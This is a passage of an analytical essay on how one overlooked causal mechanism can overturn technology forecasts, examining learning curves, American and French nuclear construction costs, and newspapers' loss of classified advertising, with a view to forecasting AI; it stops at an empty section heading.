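# How One New Mechanism Overturned Otherwise Sound Technology Forecasts, and What This Means for Forecasting AI

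## How a forecast built from parts can fail through one mechanism

Technology forecasting means predicting when a technology will arrive, how well it will work, what it will cost and how quickly people will adopt it. It became a discipline after the Second World War, when the United States government wanted to know which inventions would matter to its armed forces. Private companies adopted it widely in the 1960s and 1970s. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) groups the methods into expert judgement, extrapolation of past trends, causal models and scenarios, which large forecasts often combine.

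Some well-known forecasts went badly wrong even though most of their inputs were reasonable. Planners expected nuclear power to get cheaper, publishers expected to keep their classified advertising, and chip designers expected clock speeds to keep climbing. Others overestimated the market for supersonic airliners or underestimated how much oil and gas the United States would produce. In each case, much of the error seems to come from one causal process that the forecasters left out or gave too little weight. People now use the same tools to forecast artificial intelligence, and they want to know whether anyone can spot such a process in time.

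### Putting the parts together

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) shows why forecasters split problems up, using the example of estimating the yearly circulation of a new magazine about raising exotic animals. Hardly anyone can estimate this directly, but many people could guess how many households keep such animals, what share of them might subscribe and how many issues would appear in a year, and then multiply.

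A technology forecast is usually built from component forecasts of the technology's cost, its performance, the demand for it, the rules it must meet and the speed of its adoption. Cost and performance together determine what a user pays for a given service, and demand determines how many users there are at that price. Rules determine where and on what terms anyone may operate the technology, and the speed of adoption determines how soon users take it up.

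Real models have many more parts. *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2003) describes the one the US Energy Information Administration used until 1993. It had four modules for demand (homes, commerce, transport, industry), two for supply (oil and gas; coal), two for conversion (electricity, refining) and one for the wider economy. The agency's analysts began with an outside projection of economic growth, calculated energy demand and prices from it, adjusted growth for those prices, and repeated the calculation. They took the world oil price from a separate forecast.

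Splitting a problem into parts can make an estimate better or worse. MacGregor and Armstrong had 280 people estimate ten quantities, some directly and some by estimating their parts. Estimating the parts reduced the typical error for the yearly number of car accidents in the United States from a factor of 93 to less than 2. It raised the error for the yearly number of immigrants from Argentina from a factor of 5 to 47, because people were as unsure of the parts as of the whole. Overall, it improved five of the six estimates of very large numbers and worsened three of the four estimates of small ones.

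The error in the total also depends on whether the errors in the parts cancel or compound. O'Neill and Desai found that American energy projections made 10 to 13 years ahead missed total consumption by only about 4% on average. Consumption is the product of economic output and energy use per dollar of output. The forecasters had put the first more than 15% too high and the second more than 15% too low, so the errors largely cancelled. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the parts were sound. Errors in the same direction compound. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that when two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

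### The learning curve, and an invented example

The component that matters most in several of the historical cases is cost, and forecasters often project cost with a learning curve, also known as an experience curve or Wright's law. The rule goes back to Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane production, as *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) recounts. It relates the cost of a unit to the number of units that producers have ever made:

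$$C(x) = C_1 x^{-b}$$

Here $x$ is cumulative production, $C_1$ is the cost of the first unit and $b$ is a constant for the technology. Each doubling of $x$ multiplies the unit cost by $2^{-b}$. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls at each doubling, or $1 - 2^{-b}$. If $b$ is about 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. If $b$ is negative, so is the learning rate, and cost rises as more units are built, as it did for some nuclear reactors.

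The rule has a respectable record. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested it on 51 products. They fitted the curve to a few years of data before various past dates, then forecast the years that followed. The errors were roughly as large as their statistical model predicted. Their estimates of $b$ imply learning rates of about 45% for transistors, 23% for solar panels and 5% for wind turbines. Engineers still plan with the formula. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to separate parts of a power plant that nobody has yet built in series.

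Lafond and colleagues drew the products in that record from a set that two of them had already limited, for an earlier paper, to technologies with significant improvement, and the underlying database came from published experience curves. Such a sample cannot show how often costs rise. They also leave the cause open. Experience may lower cost, but a lower price also attracts buyers and so raises production, and either effect would produce the same curve. According to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), any mathematical description of a technology's costs is likely to fail once the technology changes substantially.

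Suppose a forecaster wants to predict total spending on a new machine. She multiplies the cost per machine by the number of buyers, the number of machines each buyer will want, and a surcharge for meeting safety rules. She expects a learning rate of 20% over five doublings of cumulative production, from the first machine to the thirty-second. But every batch in service reveals faults that force an expensive redesign, and the true learning rate is −20%.

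| Doublings | Machines built | Cost at a 20% rate | Cost at a 10% rate | Cost at a −20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 90% | 120% |
| 3 | 8 | 51% | 73% | 173% |
| 5 | 32 | 33% | 59% | 249% |

She expected the thirty-second machine to cost 33% as much as the first, but it costs 249% as much, a 7.6-fold difference. If she had been wrong by 20% on each of the other three components (buyers, orders and regulations), all in the same direction, those errors together would have made a difference of $1.2^3$, or about 1.7-fold. Her forecast could therefore be off by a factor of seven even if her work on those three components was careful.

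The ratio of actual to expected cost grows by half at every doubling, since 1.2 divided by 0.8 is 1.5. After one doubling, the wrong learning rate therefore distorts the forecast less than the three ordinary errors combined, and a forecaster checking her early data might reasonably worry about something else. The change of sign also matters a great deal. If the true rate were 10%, the final machine would cost 1.8 times what she expected, which is about as bad as the other three errors together.

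The example is simplified in that it holds production fixed. Buyers who saw the price climbing would order fewer machines, and the thirty-second might never be built. Her demand forecast would then also fail, for the same reason.

### How a mechanism enters

Here, a mechanism is a causal process that changes an outcome, such as a feedback loop, a physical limit, or a rule that forces redesign. A dominant mechanism is one that forecasters omitted or underweighted and that explains most of the gap between forecast and outcome. It can affect a forecast in three ways.

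A new mechanism can reverse a trend, as the redesigns do in the invented example. The reversal can't be foreseen from the trend line alone, because a fitted curve shows the direction of past change but not its causes. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, a review of long-range American energy forecasts, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) say that a major weakness of trend projection is that it discourages people from looking for the driving forces.

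A single mechanism can also impose or remove a limit. By the late 1970s nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley had an air conditioner, so sales to first-time buyers could no longer push up electricity demand. The California Energy Commission saw this and correctly predicted slower growth. Forecasters can also go wrong by treating a limit as permanent. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that England's finite coal would cap its prosperity, but the discovery of oil, with other advances, proved him wrong. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 computer study, predicted collapse partly because its modellers assumed fixed stocks of resources. Craig and colleagues report that the tendency to collapse disappeared when analysts allowed for innovation and substitution.

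However, a forecast can neglect a limit and still fail for a different reason. In the 1960s the energy analyst Chauncey Starr projected that the share of American energy going into electricity would keep growing exponentially, and he did not consider at what point the 100% ceiling would start to slow that growth. His trend implied 50% by 2000, but the actual share was 33%. Growth slowed long before the ceiling could have mattered, so something else must explain the error.

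Finally, one mechanism can make several components of a forecast wrong at once. Before the oil embargo of 1973, American forecasters commonly projected that energy use would grow in step with economic output. The last official forecast before the embargo put energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules, but the country used 103. Starr had made a similar projection, and both of its components were too high. The economy grew more slowly than he assumed, and each dollar of output needed less energy. In 1975, one of the official forecasters revised his figure to allow for higher prices and new policies, but he evidently gave them too little weight, because the new figure was still more than 65% too high.

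Early forecasts of the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet erred the other way, by underestimating them. The National Research Council blames a failure to imagine falling prices combining with network effects, the gain that existing users get when new ones join. Lower prices bring in users, who make the product more valuable, which brings in more users. A forecaster who treats price, value and adoption as separate questions will underestimate how much all three change.

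The same problem affects forecasts that multiply probabilities. If an event requires three steps and each has a 50% chance, multiplying gives 12.5%, which is right only if the steps are independent. If one underlying cause makes them succeed or fail together, the chance is 50%. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several forecasts of this type, including Carlsmith's 2022 forecast about AI. It also cites critics who argue that the method reliably underestimates probabilities.

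### Four questions for each case

A forecast needs to state exactly what it predicts, with a quantity, a date and any conditions, and some famous failures don't. President Nixon's 1973 plan to end oil imports by 1980 came with a graph that, as Craig and colleagues note, had little or no analysis behind it, so its failure is better evidence about politics than about forecasting. A scenario of what a country could do if it chose also differs from a prediction of what it will do.

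Checking which components of a forecast held can help locate its error. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson forecast American energy use in 2000. They assumed crude oil at roughly 25 dollars a barrel and electricity at about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, both close to the actual average prices in 2000. Their figure for total energy use was still more than 60% too high, so the error was in how they connected prices to consumption. Checking the components is just as useful when a forecast looks right. A 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future was about correct for 1980, but only because growth was faster than predicted before the oil embargo and slower after it. Its middle projection for 2000 was 141 exajoules, while actual use was 103.

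A sensitivity test can show how much of the error the mechanism explains by changing one assumption and recomputing the result. If the forecaster in the invented example gets all four components wrong, her total is off by a factor of 13. Correcting the learning rate alone reduces that to 1.7, while correcting only the other three leaves it at 7.6. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied errors add up, the learning rate accounts for 79% of the error. Other researchers ran a comparable test on energy models of the Hudson and Jorgenson type, and could get the right consumption for 2000 only by using prices several times higher than the real ones. They concluded that the models failed because they could not represent technological change that arises within the economy itself. The test makes that explanation plausible but does not exclude others, because it measures the size of the missing effect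 without identifying it.

Mechanisms look obvious in hindsight, so the record has to show that someone publicly described the process beforehand, including its direction and rough size. The physicist Amory Lovins comes close for American energy. In the 1970s he argued that efficiency could hold down consumption, and his scenario almost exactly matched total use in 2000. He was right about efficiency, the dominant mechanism, but wrong about renewable sources, which supplied 7% of that energy rather than the 26% in his scenario.

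The National Research Council distinguishes ignorance that a forecasting group could cure by consulting outsiders from ignorance that comes from lacking adequate tools to trace feedback loops and hidden dependencies. Forecasters are harder to blame if no critic outside the group had already published the answer, because they had no chance to use it. Craig and colleagues doubt that experts can usually even estimate the probability that their model has missed some crucial mechanism.

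The claim that one mechanism made a forecast fail is causal and easy to accept too quickly, so it needs evidence. A process that appeared at about the time the forecast failed may have been a symptom, or one cause among many. The claim is stronger if the error was largest where the process was strongest, and if comparable places without the process stayed on trend. Even then, a few striking failures don't show how often trends break, because estimating that requires also counting the trends that held.

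California's electricity shortages of 2000 and 2001 are a reason for caution about blaming a failure on a single cause. The state Energy Commission's forecasts of peak demand were generally within 5% of the actual figure and tended to be too high, although critics blamed it for failing to foresee the growth in demand. Craig and colleagues attribute the shortages to a dry winter that cut hydroelectric imports, rising consumption in neighbouring states, many power stations shutting down at once, utilities that had to buy on the spot market, customers whose fixed prices gave them no reason to use less, and rules that made it possible for suppliers to manipulate the market. Someone looking for a single cause could have made a decent case for several of these.

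## Nuclear power: construction costs that rose with experience

From the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, American officials expected nuclear power to grow quickly until at least the end of the century. Reactors used cheap fuel, and the industry expected larger ones to cost less to build per unit of output. The fuel stayed cheap, but construction costs rose several-fold within a decade, even after adjusting for inflation, and utilities stopped ordering reactors. Many accounts blame safety rules that kept changing during construction, but these explain only part of the increase. Forecasters also badly overestimated the demand for electricity.

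### The capacity forecasts and who made them

Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared successive forecasts of the nuclear capacity the United States would have in 1980. Capacity is given in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor.

| Year of forecast | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1967 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1974 |
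|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GW expected in 1980 | 40 | 75 | 95 | 145 | 150 | 151 | 132 | 102 |

The forecast nearly quadrupled in eight years and then fell by about a third in three years. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) reports that the country had 39.8 GW at the end of 1976. It therefore reached the 1962 forecast about four years early. To reach even the 1974 forecast, utilities would have had to add more than 15 GW a year after 1976, and the most they had ever added in a year was 9.5 GW.

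Goodman and Krymm do not name the forecasters, but the most likely source of these figures is the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. The dates of the last three revisions match those of the Commission's *Forecast of growth of nuclear power* (1971) and its two successors, *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972) and *Nuclear power growth, 1974-2000* (1974).

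The best-known forecast was for 1,200 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, when actual capacity was 98 GW. A review of energy forecasts for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences attributes it to the Energy Information Administration, part of the US Department of Energy. That is probably a mistake, because both date only from 1977, when official forecasts had already been falling for years. The Atomic Energy Commission's forecast of December 1974 ranged from 850 to 1,400 GW for 2000. Congress abolished the Commission that year (Davis 2019, *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*), and in 1975 its successor, the Energy Research and Development Administration, cut the low figure to 625 GW, according to a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In the review, the 1,200 GW forecast includes growth of almost 700 GW during the 1990s, which implies a little over 500 GW in 1990. That is within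 the Commission's range of 410 to 575 GW for that year, so the forecast seems to be the Commission's own or derived from it.

### The cost estimates behind them

In the early 1960s, government and industry generally agreed that nuclear power would not compete with coal and oil until the 1970s. Two manufacturers, General Electric and Westinghouse, changed that view by offering turnkey contracts, under which the manufacturer designed, built and licensed the whole plant for a fixed price. The first two turnkey plants cost utilities around \$180 per kilowatt of capacity after a government subsidy, while a coal plant cost between \$110 and \$160. Then, in December 1963, General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for \$132 per kilowatt with no subsidy. Because nuclear fuel was cheaper than coal, the plant's electricity would cost less than a coal plant's.

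Reactor orders rose from 7 in 1965 to 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Montgomery and Quirk report general agreement that turnkey prices were far below what the manufacturers spent on the plants. General Electric stopped offering turnkey contracts in June 1966, so most of the utilities that ordered at the peak of the boom bore the risk of cost overruns. Few reactors of comparable size had been finished when they ordered.

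The oil crisis of 1973 and 1974 made the economic case look even stronger. Goodman and Krymm calculated that a nuclear plant would save \$70 a year in fuel per kilowatt of capacity, compared with an oil-fired one. Within three to four years, those savings would cover the largest difference in construction cost they thought possible, which implies a difference of at most about \$280 per kilowatt.

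The overruns were several times larger. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) compares what utilities expected to spend when construction began with what they eventually spent. The figures below are overnight costs in 1982 dollars per kilowatt, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest or price rises during construction.

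| Construction began | Cost estimate at the start | Actual cost | Actual ÷ estimate | Months expected | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 623 | 2.1 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 361 | 1,062 | 2.9 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,407 | 3.5 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 594 | 1,891 | 3.2 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,346 | 3.8 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 794 | 2,132 | 2.7 | 74 | 112 |

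Utilities raised their estimates, but never by enough. For plants that entered construction in 1974 and 1975, they expected to pay \$615, almost exactly what plants started in 1966 and 1967 had cost. Those earlier plants took about seven and a half years to build, so they were the newest finished plants at the time. The match may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with utilities pricing each new plant at the cost of the last completed one and assuming that costs had stopped rising. Even when plants were 90% complete, the estimates were too low on average.

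The last two rows probably make the industry's record look better than it was. The sample contains only plants that were due to operate by the end of 1986, so it includes a plant begun in 1976 only if construction was expected to take about ten years or less. This leaves out the slowest projects, which tended to be expensive. Eight of the plants in these rows were unfinished, so the agency's analysts had to use the utilities' latest estimates for them.

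### How a new rule raises the cost of a half-built plant

A safety rule adds little cost beyond the equipment it requires if engineers know about it before they draw the plans. It adds much more if the regulator introduces it during construction. If the regulator decides, for example, that certain pipes need stronger supports, engineers must redesign the supports and check whether they still leave room for nearby cables and ducts. If workers have already installed the old supports, the utility pays for the original work, for tearing it out, and for replacing it out of sequence and in cramped conditions. Glenn Williams, who worked for two engineering firms during the first wave of American reactor construction, describes these three costs in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*.

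Meanwhile other crews can't start their work. The utility can pay them to wait, or lay them off and later pay to hire replacements. Morale and productivity fall, and interest accumulates on the money the utility has already borrowed. The delay also gives the regulator more time to issue further requirements before the plant is finished, and each of those can start the same sequence again.

A simple model shows how strong this feedback loop can be. Let $T_0$ be the planned construction time in years, $r$ the number of new requirements per year, and $d$ the delay in years that each one causes. Requirements keep arriving for as long as construction lasts, so the actual time $T$ satisfies

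$$T = T_0 + r\,d\,T, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad T = \frac{T_0}{1 - r\,d}.$$

If a plant should take five years to build and each requirement delays it by a tenth of a year ($d = 0.1$), it will take 7.1 years with three requirements a year ($r = 3$) and 12.5 years with six. Doubling the number of requirements per year more than triples the delay, from 2.1 years to 7.5. If $rd$ reached 1, the builders would never finish. The plants of 1970 and 1971 took 132 months instead of the expected 59. If this loop had been the only cause of delay, $rd$ would have been about 0.55.

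New regulation wasn't the only cause. Anything that forces changes on a half-built plant raises costs, including a design error, a late component or a weld that fails inspection. Contractors often started building before the engineers had finished the drawings. Williams recalls a project that had hundreds of change requests pending in a typical month, and approving one tended to create more. Delays caused by bad management also expose a plant to new rules, which then make the site even harder to manage, so researchers have struggled to say how much of the cost came from regulation.

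### What the American data show

The Energy Information Administration's study covered 75 plants that entered construction between 1966 and 1977. Their average cost, including interest and in 1982 dollars, rose from about \$700 per kilowatt for plants started in 1966 and 1967 to about \$3,100 for those started in 1974 and 1975. About \$1,800 of the \$2,400 increase, or 75%, came from using more land, labour, materials and equipment per kilowatt. The other 25% came from interest and from prices that rose faster than general inflation during construction. Real interest rates were negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981, which kept this share unusually small.

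The analysts wanted to know how much of the increase came from regulation and how much the industry's growing experience had limited it, but they couldn't separate the two. Neither a count of regulations nor the industry's cumulative capacity predicted costs better than the date construction began. Both had risen steadily over time, and a statistical analysis can separate two influences only if they sometimes move independently. The United States had too few years when, for example, utilities built many plants while the regulator issued few rules.

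They therefore used the starting date to stand for both. Other things being equal, a plant that started a year later needed about 9% more labour and materials. This figure combines the effects of experience and new rules. If experience was lowering costs by 3% a year, new rules must have been raising them by about 12%, and if experience had no effect, the rules added 9%. Both estimates exclude rules introduced during construction. The effects of those rules are part of a separate result, in which a 1% longer construction period went with a 1.2% higher overnight cost. The analysts warn that this does not show that delay itself raised costs, because long construction times also reflect design changes, rework and poor productivity, which they could not measure.

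Two other findings are hard to explain by regulation alone. Utilities that managed construction themselves built plants for about 35% less than utilities that hired outside managers, although the same federal regulator oversaw both groups. As they gained experience, their costs also fell relative to those of the other group. When outside contractors managed construction, the contractor's experience made no difference to the cost. The contractors may have learned from experience too, but the utilities that hired them did not benefit.

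Larger reactors also failed to produce the expected savings. A reactor 25% larger would have cost 12% less per kilowatt if construction time had stayed the same. But it took 18% longer to build, and the extra time was associated with a 22% higher cost, which more than cancelled the saving. Utilities kept moving to larger reactors while the rules were changing, so a forecaster who looked only at the rules would have missed this second reason that costs rose.

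Montgomery and Quirk blame the cost increases before 1970 on shortages of skilled labour and components, and on a backlog of licence applications. They blame the increases after 1970 mostly on changes that opponents of nuclear power had won in the licensing process, such as environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. They relied on a narrative history and deliberately avoided statistical models, which they thought unreliable with so few plants. Their study, written in January 1978, does show that costs were climbing steeply before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which later accounts often treat as the turning point.

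Another piece of evidence against blaming the regulator comes from a consultant's study in the early 1970s. According to the American Nuclear Society, the study found that regulatory requirements caused only about 12% of the change notices on construction sites. But the number of notices is a weak measure of cost, because one new rule on earthquakes may cost more than a hundred small corrections and may cause some of them. The study is also too early to cover the late 1970s.

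*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed work on the American record. It estimated a learning rate of −115% from the overnight costs of 107 plants, meaning that cost multiplied by 2.15 each time cumulative capacity doubled. Planning guidelines for new reactors typically assume that costs fall by 1% to 10% per doubling.

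The −115% learning rate can't apply to the industry's whole history. At that rate, three doublings of capacity would raise costs tenfold, about the increase that other researchers report for the entire period from the 1960s to the 2000s. Yet American capacity doubled more than five times between 1968, when it was 2 GW, and 2000. Costs clearly rose with experience, but a forecaster who extrapolated this rate would make the opposite error and overestimate them.

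Some reactor designs could have become cheaper even if the average did not. Eash-Gates and colleagues therefore looked separately at the four standard designs of which American utilities had built more than 8 GW. One widely used guideline assumes that costs fall by 6% per doubling beyond that point. Costs rose for all four designs. The first plant was the cheapest of its design in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth.

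They then split the cost of one common type, a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops, into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, which cover engineering services, site supervision, temporary buildings, payroll taxes and other support for construction rather than the concrete, the machinery and the labour that installs them, made up 72% of the increase. This fits with the earlier finding that quantities drove the increase, because the earlier study counts the salaries of additional engineers and supervisors as labour, while this one counts them as indirect costs. Much of the extra labour seems to have gone into designing, checking and supervising.

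The government database behind these figures includes an explanation, last updated in 1988, that lists the rapid growth of safety rules and standards, the owners' reactions to them, rework, late drawings, inflexible quality checks, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Regulation could have contributed to every item, but so could poor planning. Eash-Gates and colleagues had design drawings for the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, so they could analyze its cost in more detail. That cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules account for only part of the increase. Productivity also fell, and in recent plants it was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

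### The same technology under other regulators

If changing rules fully explained the rising costs, costs should have stayed flat where the rules were stable. France comes close to a test. Its state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), built 58 reactors of a few standard types. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 of French regulators acting independently of the government and the nuclear industry. EDF's head also recalled that managers saved proposed improvements for the next series of reactors and changed nothing in the current one. The average French reactor took 76 months to build, compared with 108 for a sample of American ones.

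Even so, Grubler estimated that the last French reactors cost about 3.4 times as much per kilowatt as the early ones, after adjusting for inflation. He thinks safety improvements played a small part in the increase. He blames the move to larger reactors, the replacement of a proven American design with a French one, and slower construction, which kept factories and skilled workers busy once the country had too many power stations.

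Grubler had no costs for individual reactors, so he estimated them by dividing EDF's total spending for each year among the reactors under construction, using an assumption about how spending is spread over a typical project. In 2012 the French national audit office published the actual construction costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, compared the two and found that Grubler's figures were accurate for the first reactors but too high for the last. Average cost growth was 3.76% a year instead of 8.97%. In a conference summary, they put the increase between the first and last units at a factor of about 1.5. The most expensive pair of reactors in their data cost about twice as much as the cheapest pair.

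They also found signs of learning, but only among reactors of the same type. Building more reactors overall did not lower costs, nor did building larger ones. Reactors with better safety records cost more, which suggests that safety improvements contributed more to rising costs than Grubler believed. But that result is fragile. They measured safety by how often a reactor later shut down unexpectedly, which doesn't measure the rules its builders had to follow. EDF also moved steadily towards larger reactors that took longer to build, so size, experience and construction time rose together, just as regulation and experience had in the United States. An ordinary regression gave no significant results, so they had to combine the variables first.

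The correction changes what we can infer from France about the American case. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque put the American cost increase from first to last unit at a factor of seven. Suppose that the French increase shows what would have happened in the United States under stable rules. On a logarithmic scale, the newer French figure of 1.5 would then account for about 21% of the American increase, while Grubler's 3.4 would account for about 63%. The newer data therefore leave much more of the increase to be explained by regulation or by the many other differences between the two countries. For example, France had one customer, one main builder and few designs, while American utilities ordered customised plants from several manufacturers. The comparison supports the idea that changes during construction are expensive, but it doesn't show that regulators caused most of those changes.

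Some countries report no lasting increase in costs. Jessica Lovering, who led a study of reactor costs in several countries for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group, told the American Nuclear Society that costs fell everywhere in the early years and were still falling in South Korea. She concluded that nothing intrinsic to the technology makes costs rise. But the earliest American plants had government support or were sold at turnkey prices below cost, so prices from that period can be misleading. Eash-Gates and colleagues also note that independently verified cost data from China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing, since most figures come from the companies that built or supplied the plants.

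The same caution applies to China, which has the most striking recent record. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) assembled construction costs from public sources and found that they had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly stable. Chinese builders usually finish a reactor in five to six years. Liu and colleagues mainly credit a deliberate shift from imported to domestic components, some of which cost half as much, but also cite stable regulation, cheap state finance and productive labour.

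A country can make the saving from replacing imports only once, and that isn't quite the kind of saving a learning curve describes. Still, China adopted more advanced safety features after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and its costs did not rise sharply. Tougher safety standards therefore don't have to lead to cost increases like those in the United States. Costs seem to escalate when the requirements or the design change after construction has begun.

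### The demand forecasts failed too

Nuclear power is an imperfect example of a dominant mechanism because demand for electricity also grew far less than planners expected. Other parts of the forecast were sound. In France, operating costs, including fuel, stayed almost flat for two decades, even though EDF often had to run its reactors below full power.

The French commission that advised the government on nuclear power predicted in 1973 that the country would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but the country used 430. A table from the French energy association Global Chance shows that the commission also repeatedly overestimated electricity use in 1985. In 1964 it predicted 410 terawatt-hours, and in its reports of 1968, 1970 and 1973 it predicted 400, but actual use was 303.

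In France, lower-than-expected demand affected the number of reactors more than their cost did. EDF had at first imagined 80 ordinary reactors and 20 fast breeders, which produce new fuel as they run, to meet demand of 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2000. The government kept building as costs rose, and drastically reduced orders in the 1980s only when it was clear that the country would have too much capacity. By then France had to export about a fifth of its nuclear electricity and encourage households to use electric heating. A state that is willing to pay can keep building reactors as costs rise, until there is too little demand for their electricity.

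American forecasts overstated both electricity demand and nuclear power's share of the supply, and a rough sensitivity test can separate the two errors. Combining the last official energy forecast before the 1973 oil embargo with Chauncey Starr's trend for electricity's share of energy use would overstate American electricity use in 2000 by a factor of about three. The 1,200 GW forecast overstated nuclear capacity by a factor of about twelve, so the remaining factor of about four comes from nuclear power supplying a smaller share of electricity than forecast. On a logarithmic scale, demand accounts for a little over 40% of the error and the smaller share for a little under 60%.

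This combines forecasts by different people, and the Atomic Energy Commission may have assumed something else about demand. Public opposition and competition from coal also contributed to the smaller share. The two errors are connected, because customers use less electricity when it costs more, and the Energy Information Administration calculated that a tripling of construction costs would raise the price of nuclear electricity by more than 140%. Failing to foresee the rise in construction costs was probably the largest single error in the forecast, but it did not outweigh everything else, unlike the wrong learning rate in the invented example.

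### Who saw it coming

The Atomic Energy Commission had evidence of most of the loop described above, including its direction and rough size, eleven years before Three Mile Island. In March 1968 it reported that the cost of nuclear plants had risen by 15% to 20% in one year. According to the American Nuclear Society's account, the report attributed about 6 percentage points of this to wages and materials. It attributed the rest to higher interest, longer construction schedules, extra structures and systems needed under new interpretations of the safety requirements, and larger financial reserves for changes to plants that were already well advanced.

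The size of the predicted increase would also have been about right. Plants that opened in the late 1960s and early 1970s had reported costs of around \$150 per kilowatt. Starting from \$150 in 1968 and adding 15% to 20% a year gives between \$460 and \$650 for 1976. The actual figure was \$560, before adjusting for inflation. The agreement is partly luck, because one year's increase is a weak basis for an eight-year forecast and the turnkey contracts had made the starting figure too low. But the available information still pointed to a much larger increase than the utilities allowed for.

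The Commission instead treated the increase as a past event, and its forecasts of capacity kept rising until 1971. In December 1974, its range for 2000 still reached 1,400 GW, although orders were already falling and cancellations were increasing. In 1975 and 1976, utilities cancelled more reactors than they ordered. Goodman and Krymm, by contrast, listed design changes, regulation, financing and public acceptance as sources of delay and uncertain costs, and remarked that nuclear forecasts depended on the forecaster's optimism and on when they were made. Their main projection for the world was nevertheless 3,600 GW by 2000.

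So people in the industry had identified the mechanism but had not asked what would happen if it continued. The utilities' cost estimates show the same gap. Plants that took longer to build also cost more, but the Energy Information Administration found no such relationship in the estimates utilities made at the start of construction. Utilities that expected a long project did not budget for the rework that long projects bring. This was partly because nobody could know which rules would come, although the 1968 report had given utilities reason to expect some.

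Planners still tend to assume that costs will fall. Eash-Gates and colleagues reported in 2020 that the estimated price of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had risen from \$14 billion to \$25 billion, and that the owners of a similar project in South Carolina had abandoned it after spending \$9 billion. Liu and colleagues report that the United States now aims to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050. Relying on faster licensing to make this affordable assumes that regulatory delay was the main cause of past cost increases. Faster licensing would reduce interest and leave less time for prices to rise, but those accounted for only a quarter of the increase in the 1986 study. They would matter more with today's positive real interest rates. To reduce the other three-quarters, a reform would also have to keep requirements from changing during construction, and utilities would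 have to finish their designs before they start to build.

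## American newspapers: the loss of classified advertising to the internet

In 2000, American newspapers took in \$48.7 billion from advertising and \$10.5 billion from readers, according to Pew Research Center's *Estimated advertising and circulation revenue of the newspaper industry*. About 40% of the advertising money came from classified advertisements, the short notices for selling cars, renting out apartments and filling jobs. Advertising revenue fell to \$25.8 billion in 2010 and \$9.6 billion in 2020, while revenue from readers barely changed. Craigslist, a website that began in San Francisco in 1995 and lets people post most such notices for free, explains little of the national decline by itself, though many accounts blame it. The loss of classifieds to all causes explains most of the decline just before the 2008 recession, but only about half of the total decline.

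### Radio, television and a constant share of the economy

Newspapers had already survived radio and television, so publishers had some reason to think they would cope with the internet. The relative constancy hypothesis, which the journalism scholar Maxwell McCombs proposed in *Mass Media in the Marketplace* (1972), also seemed to support this view. It holds that consumers and advertisers together spend a roughly constant share of the economy's income on mass media. If that were true, spending on media would grow about as fast as the economy, whatever new devices people bought.

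But the hypothesis covers all media combined. If their total share stays constant, a new medium can gain share only by taking it from the old ones, so a publisher who took the hypothesis seriously should have worried about the internet.

Raff's *Newspaper advertising expenditures* shows that newspapers' advertising revenue rose by 78% between 1950 and 1960, about as fast as the economy, even though most American households acquired a television in that decade. National advertising, which companies buy to promote their brands across the country, rose by 50%, while classified advertising rose by 113%. Classifieds supplied 18% of newspapers' advertising revenue in 1950, 22% in 1960 and 40% in 2000. Newspapers therefore survived television partly by relying more on a kind of advertising that television could not carry.

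Radio and television stations broadcast each advertisement to their whole audience at once. Someone selling a used sofa needs to reach only the few people who want one, and those people want to compare several sofas before they call anyone. A broadcaster doesn't have enough airtime for thousands of such notices, and the audience couldn't search them. A newspaper page can hold hundreds, sorted by type, and readers can skip the rest. Broadcasters could compete with newspapers for attention and brand advertising, but they didn't compete for classifieds.

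Television also did more damage than publishers' confidence suggests. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021) cites research arguing that commercial television hurt newspapers economically and reduced their coverage of local politics. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the number of American daily papers fell from 1,748 in 1970 to 1,480 in 2000. By 2000, Craigslist had reached only about ten cities.

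### Confidence at the peak

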